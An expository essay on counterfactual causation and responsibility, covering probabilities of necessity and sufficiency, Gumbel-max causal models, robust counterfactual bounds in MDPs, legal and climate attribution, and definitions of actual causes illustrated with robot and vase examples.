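In every row, the first two numbers add up to 0.5, the chance of breakage with the door open. The first and third add up to 0.4, the chance with the door shut. The final column is the share of open-door breakages that happen on days when the vase breaks only if the door is open.

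No experiment with the door alone can tell these mechanisms apart, because each day the door is either open or shut and nobody sees the other outcome. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the problem is general, because even a fully specified MDP can fit several structural causal models that give different answers about what would have happened. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) finds the same difficulty in models with several agents, and notes that the choice of causal model can strongly affect claims about causes.

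Measuring more of the environment sometimes helps. Suppose a gauge shows that half of all days are windy, and that the vase never breaks on a calm day. On windy days it always breaks with the door open, and it breaks 80% of the time with the door shut. The overall probabilities of breaking are still 0.5 with the door open and 0.4 with it shut. But a vase that broke with the door open must have broken on a windy day, so the probability that it would have survived with the door shut is 0.2. This calculation needs no assumption about the mechanism. A wind vane could likewise reveal that east and west winds have opposite effects. But if turbulence is fundamentally random, no instrument will show what would have happened with the door shut.

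### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The quantity in the last column of the table is the *probability of necessity*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the act, given that both occurred. Let $V_{\text{open}}$ and $V_{\text{shut}}$ be the values that $V$ would take on a given day if an intervention set the door open or shut. Then

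$$\text{PN} = P(V_{\text{shut}} = 0 \mid D = 1,\, V = 1).$$

Two related quantities are

$$\text{PS} = P(V_{\text{open}} = 1 \mid D = 0,\, V = 0), \qquad \text{PNS} = P(V_{\text{open}} = 1,\, V_{\text{shut}} = 0).$$

PS, the *probability of sufficiency*, is the chance that opening the door would have broken the vase on a day when the door stayed shut and the vase survived. PNS, the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, is the share of all days on which the vase would break if the door were open and would survive if the door were shut. In *Door*, PS is about 0.17 with one gust, 0.5 with independent draws and 0.83 with the two winds. PNS is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the same three cases.

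Although the two probabilities of breakage do not determine PN, they do limit it. Let $p_{\text{open}}$ and $p_{\text{shut}}$ be the chances of breakage with the door open and shut, and let $a$ be the share of days on which the vase breaks either way. Assume for now that the robot's choice is unrelated to the wind. The vase breaks only with the door open on a share $p_{\text{open}} - a$ of days, so

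$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_{\text{open}} - a}{p_{\text{open}}}.$$

The share $a$ cannot be larger than either probability of breakage. It also cannot be smaller than $p_{\text{open}} + p_{\text{shut}} - 1$, because two sets of days that together make up more than 100% have to overlap. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of $a$ into the formula gives Tian and Pearl's bounds:

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{p_{\text{shut}}}{p_{\text{open}}}\right) \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1 - p_{\text{shut}}}{p_{\text{open}}}\right).$$

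For *Door* the lower bound is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 and the upper bound is 1. One gust gives the lower bound and the two winds give the upper bound. Narrowing this range requires further assumptions, because each value in it is possible under some mechanism.

The bounds are much more useful when the harm is rare without the act. If the vase broke only 1% of the time with the door shut, PN would have to lie between 0.98 and 1. The choice of mechanism therefore hardly matters when an agent deletes files nobody else would have touched, but it matters a great deal when an act makes a fairly likely accident slightly more likely.

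An agent usually chooses its acts in response to what it observes, which complicates the calculation further. Suppose the robot opens the door on half of all days, and parcels tend to arrive when it is windy. The vase breaks on 60% of the days when the robot opens the door and on 30% of the days when it does not. An experimenter who opened the door at random would still find that the vase breaks on 50% of days with the door opened and 40% without. The lower bound calculated from the robot's log alone would seem to be 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, but part of the difference between 60% and 30% comes from the weather.

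Tian and Pearl combine the log with the experiment. The robot leaves the door shut on half of all days, and the vase breaks on 30% of them. Since the experiment's average with the door shut is 40%, the vase would have broken on 50% of the days when the robot opened the door if the door had been shut instead. Putting 0.6 and 0.5 into the bounds gives a range from about 0.17 to 0.83. In this example, combining the data corrects the lower bound and also lowers the upper one, which neither source could do alone.

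PN is fully determined if we assume *monotonicity*, which here means that opening the door never saves a vase that would have broken with the door shut. The "breaks only if shut" column is then zero, and PN equals its lower bound of 0.2. In medicine, the corresponding assumption is that exposure to a hazard never protects anyone. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity but cannot confirm it, because it concerns both outcomes on the same day, and only one of them can be observed.

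*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimates under monotonicity and, separately, under conditional independence, and notes that both assumptions may fail in practice. Treating the two outcomes in *Door* as independent would give 0.6. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) instead uses partial knowledge of how variables affect one another to rule out some mechanisms, which narrows the range. The wind gauge shows how much the range can narrow in a favourable case.

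### Gumbel-max models and counterfactual stability

Monotonicity applies directly to a vase that either breaks or survives, but most MDPs have many possible next states with no natural order. Oberst and Sontag give an example with outcomes numbered 1 to 4. The actual act gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. Another act would have given them probabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

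A simulator could produce these outcomes by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into four pieces, each as long as the probability of one outcome, and drawing a random number to see which piece it falls in. If the pieces are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5 to produce outcome 2. Under the other act, the same number falls in the piece for outcome 3. If the order were 1, 2, 4, 3, it would fall in the piece for outcome 4. An arbitrary choice in the code therefore changes what would have happened. The switch to outcome 3 is also odd, because the other act makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the chance of outcome 2 unchanged.

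Oberst and Sontag rule out such switches with a condition they call *counterfactual stability*. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the actual act and $q_i$ its probability under the alternative. If $i$ occurred, then $j$ could have occurred instead only if

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The outcome could have been $j$ instead of $i$ only if the alternative act multiplies the chance of $j$ by more than it multiplies the chance of $i$. In *Door*, shutting the door multiplies the chance of breakage by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and the chance of survival by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. So a vase that broke with the door open might have survived with it shut, but a vase that survived with the door open could not have broken with it shut. This again makes the "breaks only if shut" column zero, so PN is 0.2. Oberst and Sontag proved that stability implies monotonicity when there are two acts and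 two outcomes.

With more than two outcomes, stability may still leave several answers. Oberst and Sontag chose a particular mechanism that satisfies it, the *Gumbel-max model*. For each possible outcome $j$, a computer draws a random number $g_j$ from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve, by setting $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$ with $u_j$ uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is the one with the highest score:

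$$\text{outcome} = \arg\max_j \,\big(\log p_j + g_j\big).$$

This rule produces each outcome with the right probability. To work out what would have happened under another act, we keep numbers $g_j$ consistent with the observed outcome, replace each $p_j$ with $q_j$, and find the new highest score. Another outcome can overtake the observed one only if its log-probability has risen relative to that of the observed outcome, so the model is stable.

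Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, derived a formula for the chance that the same outcome occurs under both acts:

$$P(i \text{ under both}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i}, \frac{q_j}{q_i}\right)}.$$

For a broken vase, the two ratios are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the chance that it breaks either way is 1/2.5 = 0.4. This is the same as with one gust, and PN is again 0.2.

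Oberst and Sontag used the model to debug a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients treated by a near-optimal policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned an MDP and a new policy from the remaining data. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the original, although it was worse. The counterfactual estimate was similarly optimistic.

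The counterfactuals were useful because they identified individual patients to examine. In about 10% of the cases, the model implied that a patient who died would most likely have lived under the new policy. One such patient had dangerously low glucose at the times when the new policy would have stopped treatment. The learned model had no glucose variable, so it wrongly predicted a quick discharge. Someone reading the patient's chart could find this mistake, but the Gumbel-max assumption could not have corrected it, because the accuracy of a same-noise counterfactual is limited by the accuracy of its transition model.

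The case for Gumbel-max as a theory of what would have happened is weaker. Haugh and Singal showed that it is not the only mechanism that satisfies stability, though Oberst and Sontag had known of no other that could also represent every set of outcome probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows that Gumbel-max becomes unique under a further assumption, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, that each outcome has a score plus random noise and the one with the highest total occurs. Someone who uses the model has to accept this assumption, and it is hard to see why it would hold for the air around a vase.

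Stability can permit implausible answers. Haugh and Singal imagine a patient whose outcome can be "bad", "better" or "best". The probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose an untreated patient's outcome is "better", and doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Stability still allows that this patient's outcome would have been "bad" with treatment, because the chance of "bad" stays the same while the chance of "better" falls. Lorberbom and colleagues' formula implies that a Gumbel-max model would give this impossible result a probability of about 6%.

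*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) reports another odd result, in which the Gumbel-max model can make an event more likely in the counterfactual world after we observe that it did not happen. In a small MDP, an agent could have reached a certain state but did not. Starting from a different position, its ordinary chance of reaching that state was 0.6, and the model raised this to 0.65.

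Lorberbom and colleagues propose choosing a mechanism for its usefulness, for example because it gives the least variable estimates of a treatment's effect. This is sensible when the goal is to estimate an average effect, since every mechanism consistent with the probabilities gives the same average. But usefulness is a poor basis for blaming a robot for breaking a particular vase, because a mechanism that gives less variable estimates can still be wrong about what the wind would have done.

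### Bounds that do not depend on one mechanism

A more cautious approach is to report the whole range of answers that the MDP allows. The calculation is short in *Door* because there are only four kinds of day, but it can be much larger in other MDPs. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the noise in a single step can take $|S|^{|S||A|}$ values, one for each way of assigning a next state to every combination of state and action. With 10 states and two actions, that is $10^{20}$ values.

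Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas give the exact bounds without searching through all these possibilities. Without further assumptions, the chance that the vase would have survived is between 0.2 and 1, as in Tian and Pearl's analysis. They also give a version of the bounds that assumes counterfactual stability and what they call *counterfactual monotonicity*. The latter means that seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual world, and that failing to see a possible outcome cannot make it more likely.

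With both assumptions, the range in *Door* is 0.2 to 0.6. Because the vase did not survive, the chance that it would have survived behind a shut door cannot exceed the ordinary chance of 0.6. Stability gave exactly 0.2 before, but a range remains here because Lally and colleagues apply the conditions only to the transition that occurred. Oberst and Sontag's condition also restricts what would have happened on days when the vase survived, which rules out independent draws.

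The width of the range depends on the environment. In a fairly predictable grid world, Lally and colleagues' bounds had an average width of 0.08 with both assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a more random version of the same world, the average widths were 0.55 and 0.65, so most of the uncertainty remains even if one accepts both assumptions.

Lally and colleagues used the bounds to work out what an agent should have done. They chose the policy with the best guaranteed result over all the mechanisms in the range, and compared this cautious policy with one based on Gumbel-max. In Frozen Lake, a standard test in which an agent crosses slippery ice, the average worst-case value was 37.3 for the cautious policy and 2.6 for the Gumbel-max policy. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model. A drawback of the cautious policy is that it kept to the agent's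 actual actions when it could not guarantee an improvement in the more random grid world.

These results assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but in practice someone has to estimate them. After 100 trials with the door open and 100 with it shut, each estimated chance of breakage is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. The true values might both be 0.45, which would mean that the door makes no difference and that the lower bound on PN falls from 0.2 to 0.

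*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the bounds to cover both problems. The method starts with a range for each transition probability and computes counterfactual bounds that hold for every MDP in those ranges and every causal model that fits it. In one test, the true value of a policy was 333. With exact probabilities, the bounds on its counterfactual value ran on average from 249 to 387. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 simulated paths, they ran from 183 to 398, and with a million paths, from 241 to 389. More data brought the bounds closer to those from exact probabilities but could not remove the uncertainty about the mechanism.

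The new method also finds the smallest set of actions that would have had to change to guarantee a better result on average. In one run, an agent in a grid world walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept the agent out of the fire on most counterfactual paths, but it would not have reached its goal. Changing two actions would have brought it to the goal on more than 60% of counterfactual paths. Gumbel-max models often underestimated how many changes were necessary. Lally and colleagues describe these sets of actions as a probabilistic counterpart to actual causes.

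### Morgenbesser's coin

All these methods hold the noise fixed while changing the act. This is easy to defend if the noise stands for unmeasured facts, such as the strength of a gust. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense when an outcome is a matter of pure chance.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone offers you a bet on a coin toss, and you decline. The coin then lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads you would have won, because your bet would not have affected the coin. But suppose the toss is fundamentally random, so that nothing determined the result until the coin landed. If you had bet, the toss would still have been in the future, with an even chance of heads or tails, so it is unclear what justifies saying that the coin would have landed heads.

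People who hold the coin fixed appeal to causal independence. If an act has no influence on an event, then changing the act gives no reason to suppose that the event would have been different. Without this principle, we could attribute events to acts that had no influence on them. Suppose a robot blinks a light, and a vase in another city has a 0.4 chance of breaking whether or not it does so. The vase breaks. If we redraw all later chance events when we imagine the robot not blinking, the vase has a 0.6 chance of surviving, so the blink gets a probability of necessity of 0.6. The blink would get the same number for every other vase that broke by chance with that probability, so this method is useless for attribution.

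One reply is that the judgement about the coin comes from everyday experience with coins, whose motion is in practice close to deterministic. Someone who really believed the toss was random should say only that the bet would have had an even chance of winning. Another objection is that the rule for holding events fixed already uses the idea that the act did not influence them. David Lewis's theory defines causation by counterfactuals, so it would be circular if the counterfactuals depended on which events the act had caused.

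Circularity is a smaller problem for a designer than for Lewis, because a structural causal model starts with equations that show which variables affect which. The distant vase example is also a strong reason to hold uninfluenced events fixed, but it does not settle what to do when the act is part of the random process. Suppose you had tossed the coin yourself, with your right hand, and it had landed heads. Few people would be confident that it would still have landed heads if you had used your left hand.

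*Door* contains both kinds of chance. Opening the door does not change the weather in the street, so the gust should stay the same, but it does change how air moves through the hall. If all the randomness is in the street, the same gust determines both outcomes and PN is 0.2. If it all arises inside the hall, after the air has passed the door, there may be no fact about how it would have turned out, and independent draws give a PN of 0.6. To choose between these numbers, a designer has to decide where the randomness arises.

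Using a single noise term for each step of an MDP hides this distinction. If the MDP records whether you bet, and we assume nothing about the mechanism, the probability that the coin would still have landed heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Counterfactual stability makes heads certain, because the bet changes neither outcome's probability. That agrees with the usual judgement, but stability also makes heads certain if you had tossed the coin with your other hand, because it compares only probabilities and ignores whether the act affected the toss. A structural model with a separate noise term for the coin can make the distinction.

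Lally and colleagues' bounds determine the random outcome in one case without any choice by the modeller. If the counterfactual world reaches the same state at the same step and the agent takes the same action, the next state must be the one that actually occurred. For example, suppose a robot could have taken another route to the hall and arrived at the same step in exactly the same state. If it then took the same actions as it actually did, the same outcomes would follow.

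An ordinary same-noise counterfactual keeps the luck fixed but recomputes everything that follows from the changed act. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, distinguish this from also keeping intermediate events at their actual values. If your bet would have led a friend to bet too, the same-noise counterfactual includes the friend's bet.

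### Doubling of risk in court

Courts must decide cases even when no one can identify the mechanism. A person who fell ill after exposure to a chemical may have to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a *doubling of risk* rule, under which the defendant is responsible if the illness is more than twice as common among exposed people as among others.

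The rule follows from the lower bound on PN. Let RR be the relative risk, the chance of illness with exposure divided by the chance without it. Then

$$\text{PN} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\text{RR}},$$

so a relative risk above 2 means that PN is above 0.5, provided nothing else explains the difference between the groups. But a relative risk below 2 does not show that PN is below 0.5. In *Door* the relative risk is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the rule would clear the robot. If the mechanism is the two winds, the robot's opening of the door was necessary for every vase that broke while the door was open.

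The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to treating relative risk as a measure of the probability of causation. Tian and Pearl credit them with the point that this probability depends on the process that generates the data, even when the exposed and unexposed groups are perfectly comparable. Two chemicals with the same relative risk can therefore cause very different shares of the illnesses among people exposed to them.

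Greenland and Robins also stressed that an exposure can bring an illness forward. Suppose that among 100 unexposed workers, 20 fall ill by age 70 and 30 by age 75, and that exposure makes each of these illnesses start five years earlier. Among 100 exposed workers, 30 then fall ill by 70. The relative risk at that age is 1.5, so the rule would reject all 30 claims. Only a third of these workers would have been well at 70 without the exposure, but all 30 lost five years of health because of it.

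The workers' case depends on whether the court asks about illness by a certain age or about when the illness began. *Second Robot* is similarly ambiguous. If the outcome is the vase being broken by the end of the day, robot A's collision has a probability of necessity of zero, but A broke the vase sooner than B would have.

### Attributing heatwaves to emissions

Climate scientists face a related problem when they study how far greenhouse gas emissions caused a particular heatwave. They run climate models with and without human emissions and compare how often a heatwave of that kind occurs. They then compute the *fraction of attributable risk*, $1 - p_{\text{without}}/p_{\text{with}}$, where $p_{\text{without}}$ and $p_{\text{with}}$ are the two frequencies. This is the same lower bound on PN, and it equals PN if emissions never prevent such a heatwave.

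In a 2004 study of the 2003 European heatwave, Peter Stott and colleagues concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer that hot. This corresponds to an attributable fraction of at least 0.5. The probability of sufficiency can be much lower. Suppose emissions raise the chance of an extreme summer from 1 in 1,250 per year to 1 in 125. Under monotonicity, the probability of necessity is then 0.9, but the probability of sufficiency is only about 0.007. If an extreme summer occurs, it probably would not have happened without the emissions, but the emissions are far from enough to produce one in any given year.

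The result also depends on how scientists define the event. Stecher and Baumgärtner (2024), in *Quantifying agents’ causal responsibility in dynamical systems*, note that attribution studies define a heatwave by a temperature threshold, and cite earlier work that calls this choice largely arbitrary. Suppose summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and emissions shift the whole curve up by 1 degree. The fraction of attributable risk is then about 0.68 for summers more than 1 degree above the old average, and about 0.94 for summers more than 3 degrees above it.

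A same-noise counterfactual can give a definite answer for a particular summer. If emissions simply added 1 degree to every summer, a summer 3.4 degrees above the old average would have been 2.4 degrees above it without them, and would not have passed the 3-degree threshold. A summer 4.5 degrees above the average would have passed it anyway. The figure of 0.94 is an average over all summers above the threshold, but if the assumption about the added degree is right, we can tell from this summer's temperature whether it would have passed the threshold without emissions.

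### Responsibility in changing systems

Stecher and Baumgärtner developed a measure for systems that keep changing after the agent acts, such as a fish stock after a company discharges pollutants into a river. Their measure multiplies two numbers. The *degree of necessity* is how much more likely the act made the observed state, relative to its probability with the act. The *degree of sufficiency* is how far the observed state differs from the state that would have occurred without the act, relative to the larger of the two. If $x^a$ is the observed state, $x$ the state without the act, and $P^a$ and $P$ the probabilities of a state close to $x^a$ with and without the act, then

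$$R = \frac{P^a - P}{P^a} \cdot \frac{|x^a - x|}{\max(x^a, x)},$$

or zero if the act did not make the observed state more likely.

The degree of necessity depends on the relative change in probability. An act that raises the probability of a state from 0.1 to 0.4 has a degree of necessity of 0.75. An act that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 also adds 0.3, but its degree of necessity is only 0.33. If the first act leaves 20 tonnes of fish instead of 40, its degree of sufficiency is 0.5, and the agent's responsibility is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

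Stecher and Baumgärtner calculate what the state would have been without the act by keeping the luck the same. Their equations describe how the stock grows and how random shocks affect it. They infer which shocks produced the observed history, then run the equations with the same shocks but without the act. This gives one answer because they assume they know exactly how shocks enter the system. If the shocks cannot be separated from the rest of the dynamics, they suggest using the average state without the act, which no longer keeps the luck the same.

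The measure shows how responsibility can change with time. In one simulation, an agent reduces a fish stock from 40 to 20 in a lake that can support 80. Responsibility is high at first and then fades, because the stock approaches 80 with or without the reduction. In another, stocks below 30 tend to die out, so the same reduction has a lasting effect, and expected responsibility rises towards its maximum as the stock collapses. Stecher and Baumgärtner generalise from such simulations to other systems, but exclude those with cyclical or chaotic behaviour.

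They judge an act before its results are known by averaging responsibility over everything that might happen, and afterward by computing it for the state that occurred. This distinction matches the one between general effects and actual causes.

In *Door*, the measure has a weakness: it in effect discounts for chance twice. Let the state be 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is intact. The degree of necessity for a breakage is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the same gust decides whether the vase breaks with the door open and whether it breaks with the door shut, and a gauge shows that the gust's strength was 0.55. The vase would then certainly have survived with the door shut, so the degree of sufficiency is 1. The robot's responsibility is still only 0.2, because the formula multiplies the degree of sufficiency, which is for this day, by the degree of necessity, which covers all days. Over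 all breakages with the door open, a fifth get a responsibility of 0.2 and the rest get zero, so the average is 0.04, although the probability of necessity is 0.2.

It also assigns no responsibility for an act that lowered the chance of the harm. The robot that moved a vase off a wobbly shelf gets zero when a lamp falls on the vase, even if the vase would have been safe on the shelf. This may suit a designer who wants to encourage careful acts, but it does not use the same-noise comparison in exactly the cases where a sensible act caused harm through bad luck.

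## Definitions of an actual cause, tested on preemption and overdetermination

*Second Robot* and *Two Spills* are difficult even without randomness. People can agree on every mechanism and event in these cases and still disagree about which robot broke the vase or killed the fish. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of an actual cause to settle such disagreements.

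### Where the but-for test fails

In *Second Robot*, let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if robots A and B set out along the path. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be 1 if they hit the vase while it is still intact, and let $V$ be 1 if the vase is broken at the end of the day. A goes first, so B can hit the intact vase only if A does not:

$$H_A = A, \qquad H_B = B \times (1 - H_A), \qquad V = \max(H_A, H_B).$$

Both robots set out, so $H_A = 1$, $H_B = 0$ and $V = 1$. If we set $A = 0$, then $H_A = 0$, so $H_B = 1$ and $V = 1$. The vase still breaks, so A fails the but-for test. B fails it too, because A breaks the vase whether or not B sets out.

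In *Two Spills*, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be 1 if the first and second robots, respectively, spill their fluid, and let $F$ be 1 if the fish die. Then $F = \max(S_1, S_2)$. Changing $S_1$ to 0 leaves $F = \max(0, 1) = 1$, and changing only $S_2$ to 0 also leaves $F = 1$. So under the test, no robot counts as a cause in either case, although only the robots harmed the vase or the fish.

A would pass if the outcome included the exact time of the breakage, but so would anyone who had delayed A by a second as it left its dock. Including the exact time also does not help with the spills if either one alone would have killed the fish at the same moment.

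### Lewis's chains of dependence

David Lewis kept the but-for test but applied it to each step in a chain of events. An event E *causally depends* on an event C if both occurred and E would not have occurred without C (Günther, *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*). For Lewis, C is a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

Fenton-Glynn's *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (2016) describes two mafia bosses, Corleone and Barzini, who each order a gunman to kill the same police chief. Corleone's man arrives first and kills him. Without Corleone's order the chief would still have died, because Barzini's man was on his way. But if Corleone's man had fired and missed, bodyguards would have rushed the chief to safety before the other gunman arrived. The death therefore depends on the shot hitting, and the hit depends on Corleone's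 order, so the order is a cause through this chain of dependence.

This is *early preemption*, in which something cuts off the backup before the main process is complete. *Second Robot* is a case of *late preemption*, in which the backup keeps running until the outcome makes it irrelevant. The obvious chain runs from A setting out, to A hitting the vase, to the vase breaking. The last link fails because if A had set out but missed, B would have arrived a second later and broken the vase. Adding more steps between A's departure and the collision does not help, because B is still on its way at every step. There is no chain in *Two Spills* either, because the fish would still have died if either one of the robots' fluids had been absent.

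Chains of dependence can also include things that shouldn't count as causes. Suppose robot A stays in its dock and robot B breaks the vase. The breakage depends on B's collision, which depends on A staying in its dock, because A would otherwise have reached the vase first. If staying in the dock counts as an event, then the idle robot is a cause of the breakage.

### The NESS test

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an alternative test, which Richard Wright refined, that does not depend on what would have happened without the act. Under this test, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). This means that some set of conditions that actually held was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the cause. Halpern (2008) complained in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that the test lacked a clear definition of "sufficient".

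Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, supplied one with structural equations. A set of facts is sufficient for $E = e$ if the equation for $E$ gives $e$ whatever values the other variables in the model take. Then $C = c$ is a *direct NESS cause* of $E = e$ if there is a set of facts $W = w$, possibly empty, such that

1. $C = c$ and $W = w$ actually hold,
2. $C = c$ and $W = w$ together are sufficient for $E = e$, and
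3. $W = w$ alone is not sufficient for $E = e$.

A *NESS cause* is anything connected to the outcome by a chain of direct NESS causes.

In *Second Robot*, $A = 1$ is sufficient for $H_A = 1$, and $H_A = 1$ is sufficient for $V = 1$, so A's setting out is a cause. B could have contributed only by hitting the vase, and it did not, so no chain leads from B to the breakage. In *Two Spills*, each spill is sufficient for the fish to die, and the empty set is not, so each spill is a cause even though the other is also sufficient.

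Both verdicts seem right, but the definition still has a problem with the idle robot. If A stays in its dock, then $H_A = 0$. Together with $B = 1$, this is sufficient for B to hit the vase, and $B = 1$ alone is not, so A's inaction is a NESS cause of the breakage. Beckers calls the equivalent result in the story of Suzy and Billy unacceptable. It would be a serious defect in an impact measure too, because a robot could be penalized for an accident it had stayed out of.

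### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Another approach, from Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, is to look for hidden dependence by applying the but-for test after changing or fixing some other variables. Much of their definition restricts which changes are allowed.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares the original version of 2001, an update of 2005 and a new version of his own. In the original, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets these conditions, where $X$ may be one variable or several:

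- **AC1.** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually hold.
- **AC2(a).** We can divide the model's variables into a group $Z$, which includes $X$, and a group $W$, so that the outcome disappears when we set $X$ to some other value $x'$ and $W$ to some values $w$.
- **AC2(b).** With $X$ at its actual value and $W$ at $w$, the outcome occurs, even if we also set any of the variables in $Z$ to their actual values.
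- **AC3.** No smaller part of $X$ meets the conditions above.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

For robot A, the witness is $W = \{B\}$ with $B$ set to 0. With B in its dock, the vase breaks if A sets out and survives if A stays, which satisfies both parts of AC2. Robot B is not a cause, because the corresponding witness, with $A$ set to 0, fails AC2(b). That condition must also hold when $H_B$ is kept at its actual value of 0, since B did not hit the vase. But with $A = 0$, $B = 1$ and $H_B = 0$, the vase survives.

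In *Two Spills*, we can set $S_2$ to 0. The fish then die if the first robot spills its fluid and live if it does not, so the first spill is a cause. The second spill is also a cause, by the same argument.

The original definition was too permissive in other cases. In an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots it, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause because it lets us imagine that B shot and C did not. The updated definition requires the outcome to occur even if we make only some of the changes in $W$. If we remove C's shot but leave B's gun unfired, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

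Halpern's modified definition is simpler. It keeps AC1 and AC3 but replaces AC2 with a single condition: there must be a set $W$, with actual values $w^*$, such that

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\;\neg\varphi.$$

The definition requires that the outcome disappear when we change $X$ and freeze some other variables, using only the values they actually had. For robot A the witness is now $W = \{H_B\}$, frozen at 0. Changing $A$ to 0 gives $H_A = 0$ and therefore $V = \max(0, 0) = 0$, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because A still breaks the vase when B stays in its dock, whichever variables we freeze.

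The definitions give different results for *Two Spills*. Under the modified version we can no longer set $S_2$ to 0 while testing $S_1$, because the second robot did spill its fluid, so neither spill passes the test alone. But if we treat both spills as one candidate cause and change them together, the fish live, so the pair is the cause and each spill is only *part of a cause*. Halpern counts this as an advantage. If both spills had been needed to kill the fish, each would be a cause in its own right under every version, so the modified definition distinguishes overdetermination from a joint cause, while the original does not.

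Under the modified definition, an agent can also avoid being counted as even part of a cause. Suppose the second robot spills its fluid exactly when the first one does. Changing the first robot's behaviour would then save the fish, so the first robot's spill is a cause by itself. AC3 therefore rules out the pair, and the second robot is not part of any cause, although it poured a lethal dose into the pond. Rosenberg and Glymour object to this in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name. They give the example of a gang leader whose henchmen always shoot when he does. Only the leader counts as a cause of the victim's death, which they call "morally intolerable".

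The result makes more sense for a machine. Rosenberg and Glymour agree that if one stuck component makes another misbehave, an engineer should replace the stuck one. But the modified definition gives an incomplete answer to the question of which robots poisoned the pond. Both robots are causes under the original definition and the NESS test.

### Counterfactual NESS

Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier developed a definition under which an act is a cause of an outcome only if it is a NESS cause of that outcome and some alternative act would not have been. A's only alternative was to stay in its dock, which would also have been a NESS cause of the breakage, through B. Under this definition, A's setting out was therefore not a cause.

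Beckers later called this verdict mistaken and changed the definition to take account of the path by which an act leads to an outcome. $C = c$ is a *counterfactual NESS cause* of $E = e$ if

1. $C = c$ is a NESS cause of $E = e$ along some path $p$, and
2. there is another value $c'$ such that $C = c'$ would not have been a NESS cause of $E = e$ along $p$, or along any path that uses only variables in $p$.

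When A sets out, the path to the breakage runs through $H_A$. If A had stayed, the path would have run through $H_A$ and then $H_B$. The actual path does not contain $H_B$, so A changed how the vase broke and is therefore a cause.

The definition gives the opposite result for the idle robot. When A stays and B breaks the vase, the path runs through $H_A$ and $H_B$. If A had set out, the path would have run through $H_A$ alone, which is already in the actual path. A's inaction therefore fails the second condition and is not a cause. In *Two Spills*, each robot's spill is a direct NESS cause and its restraint would not have been one, so each spill is a cause.

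### Switches and an unnecessary antidote

Several of these definitions are less convincing when an act changes only the route to an outcome. In a standard example by the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train along the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Most people would deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. The same applies to a robot that turns a valve so that leaking fluid reaches a pond through the east pipe instead of the west one.

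Suppose the model has a separate variable for whether the train is on each track. If we hold the left-track variable at its actual value of 0 and imagine that the engineer did not flip the switch, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. So the flip is a cause under all the Halpern–Pearl definitions. It is also a NESS cause and a counterfactual NESS cause, because it leads to the arrival by a path that leaving the switch alone would not have used.

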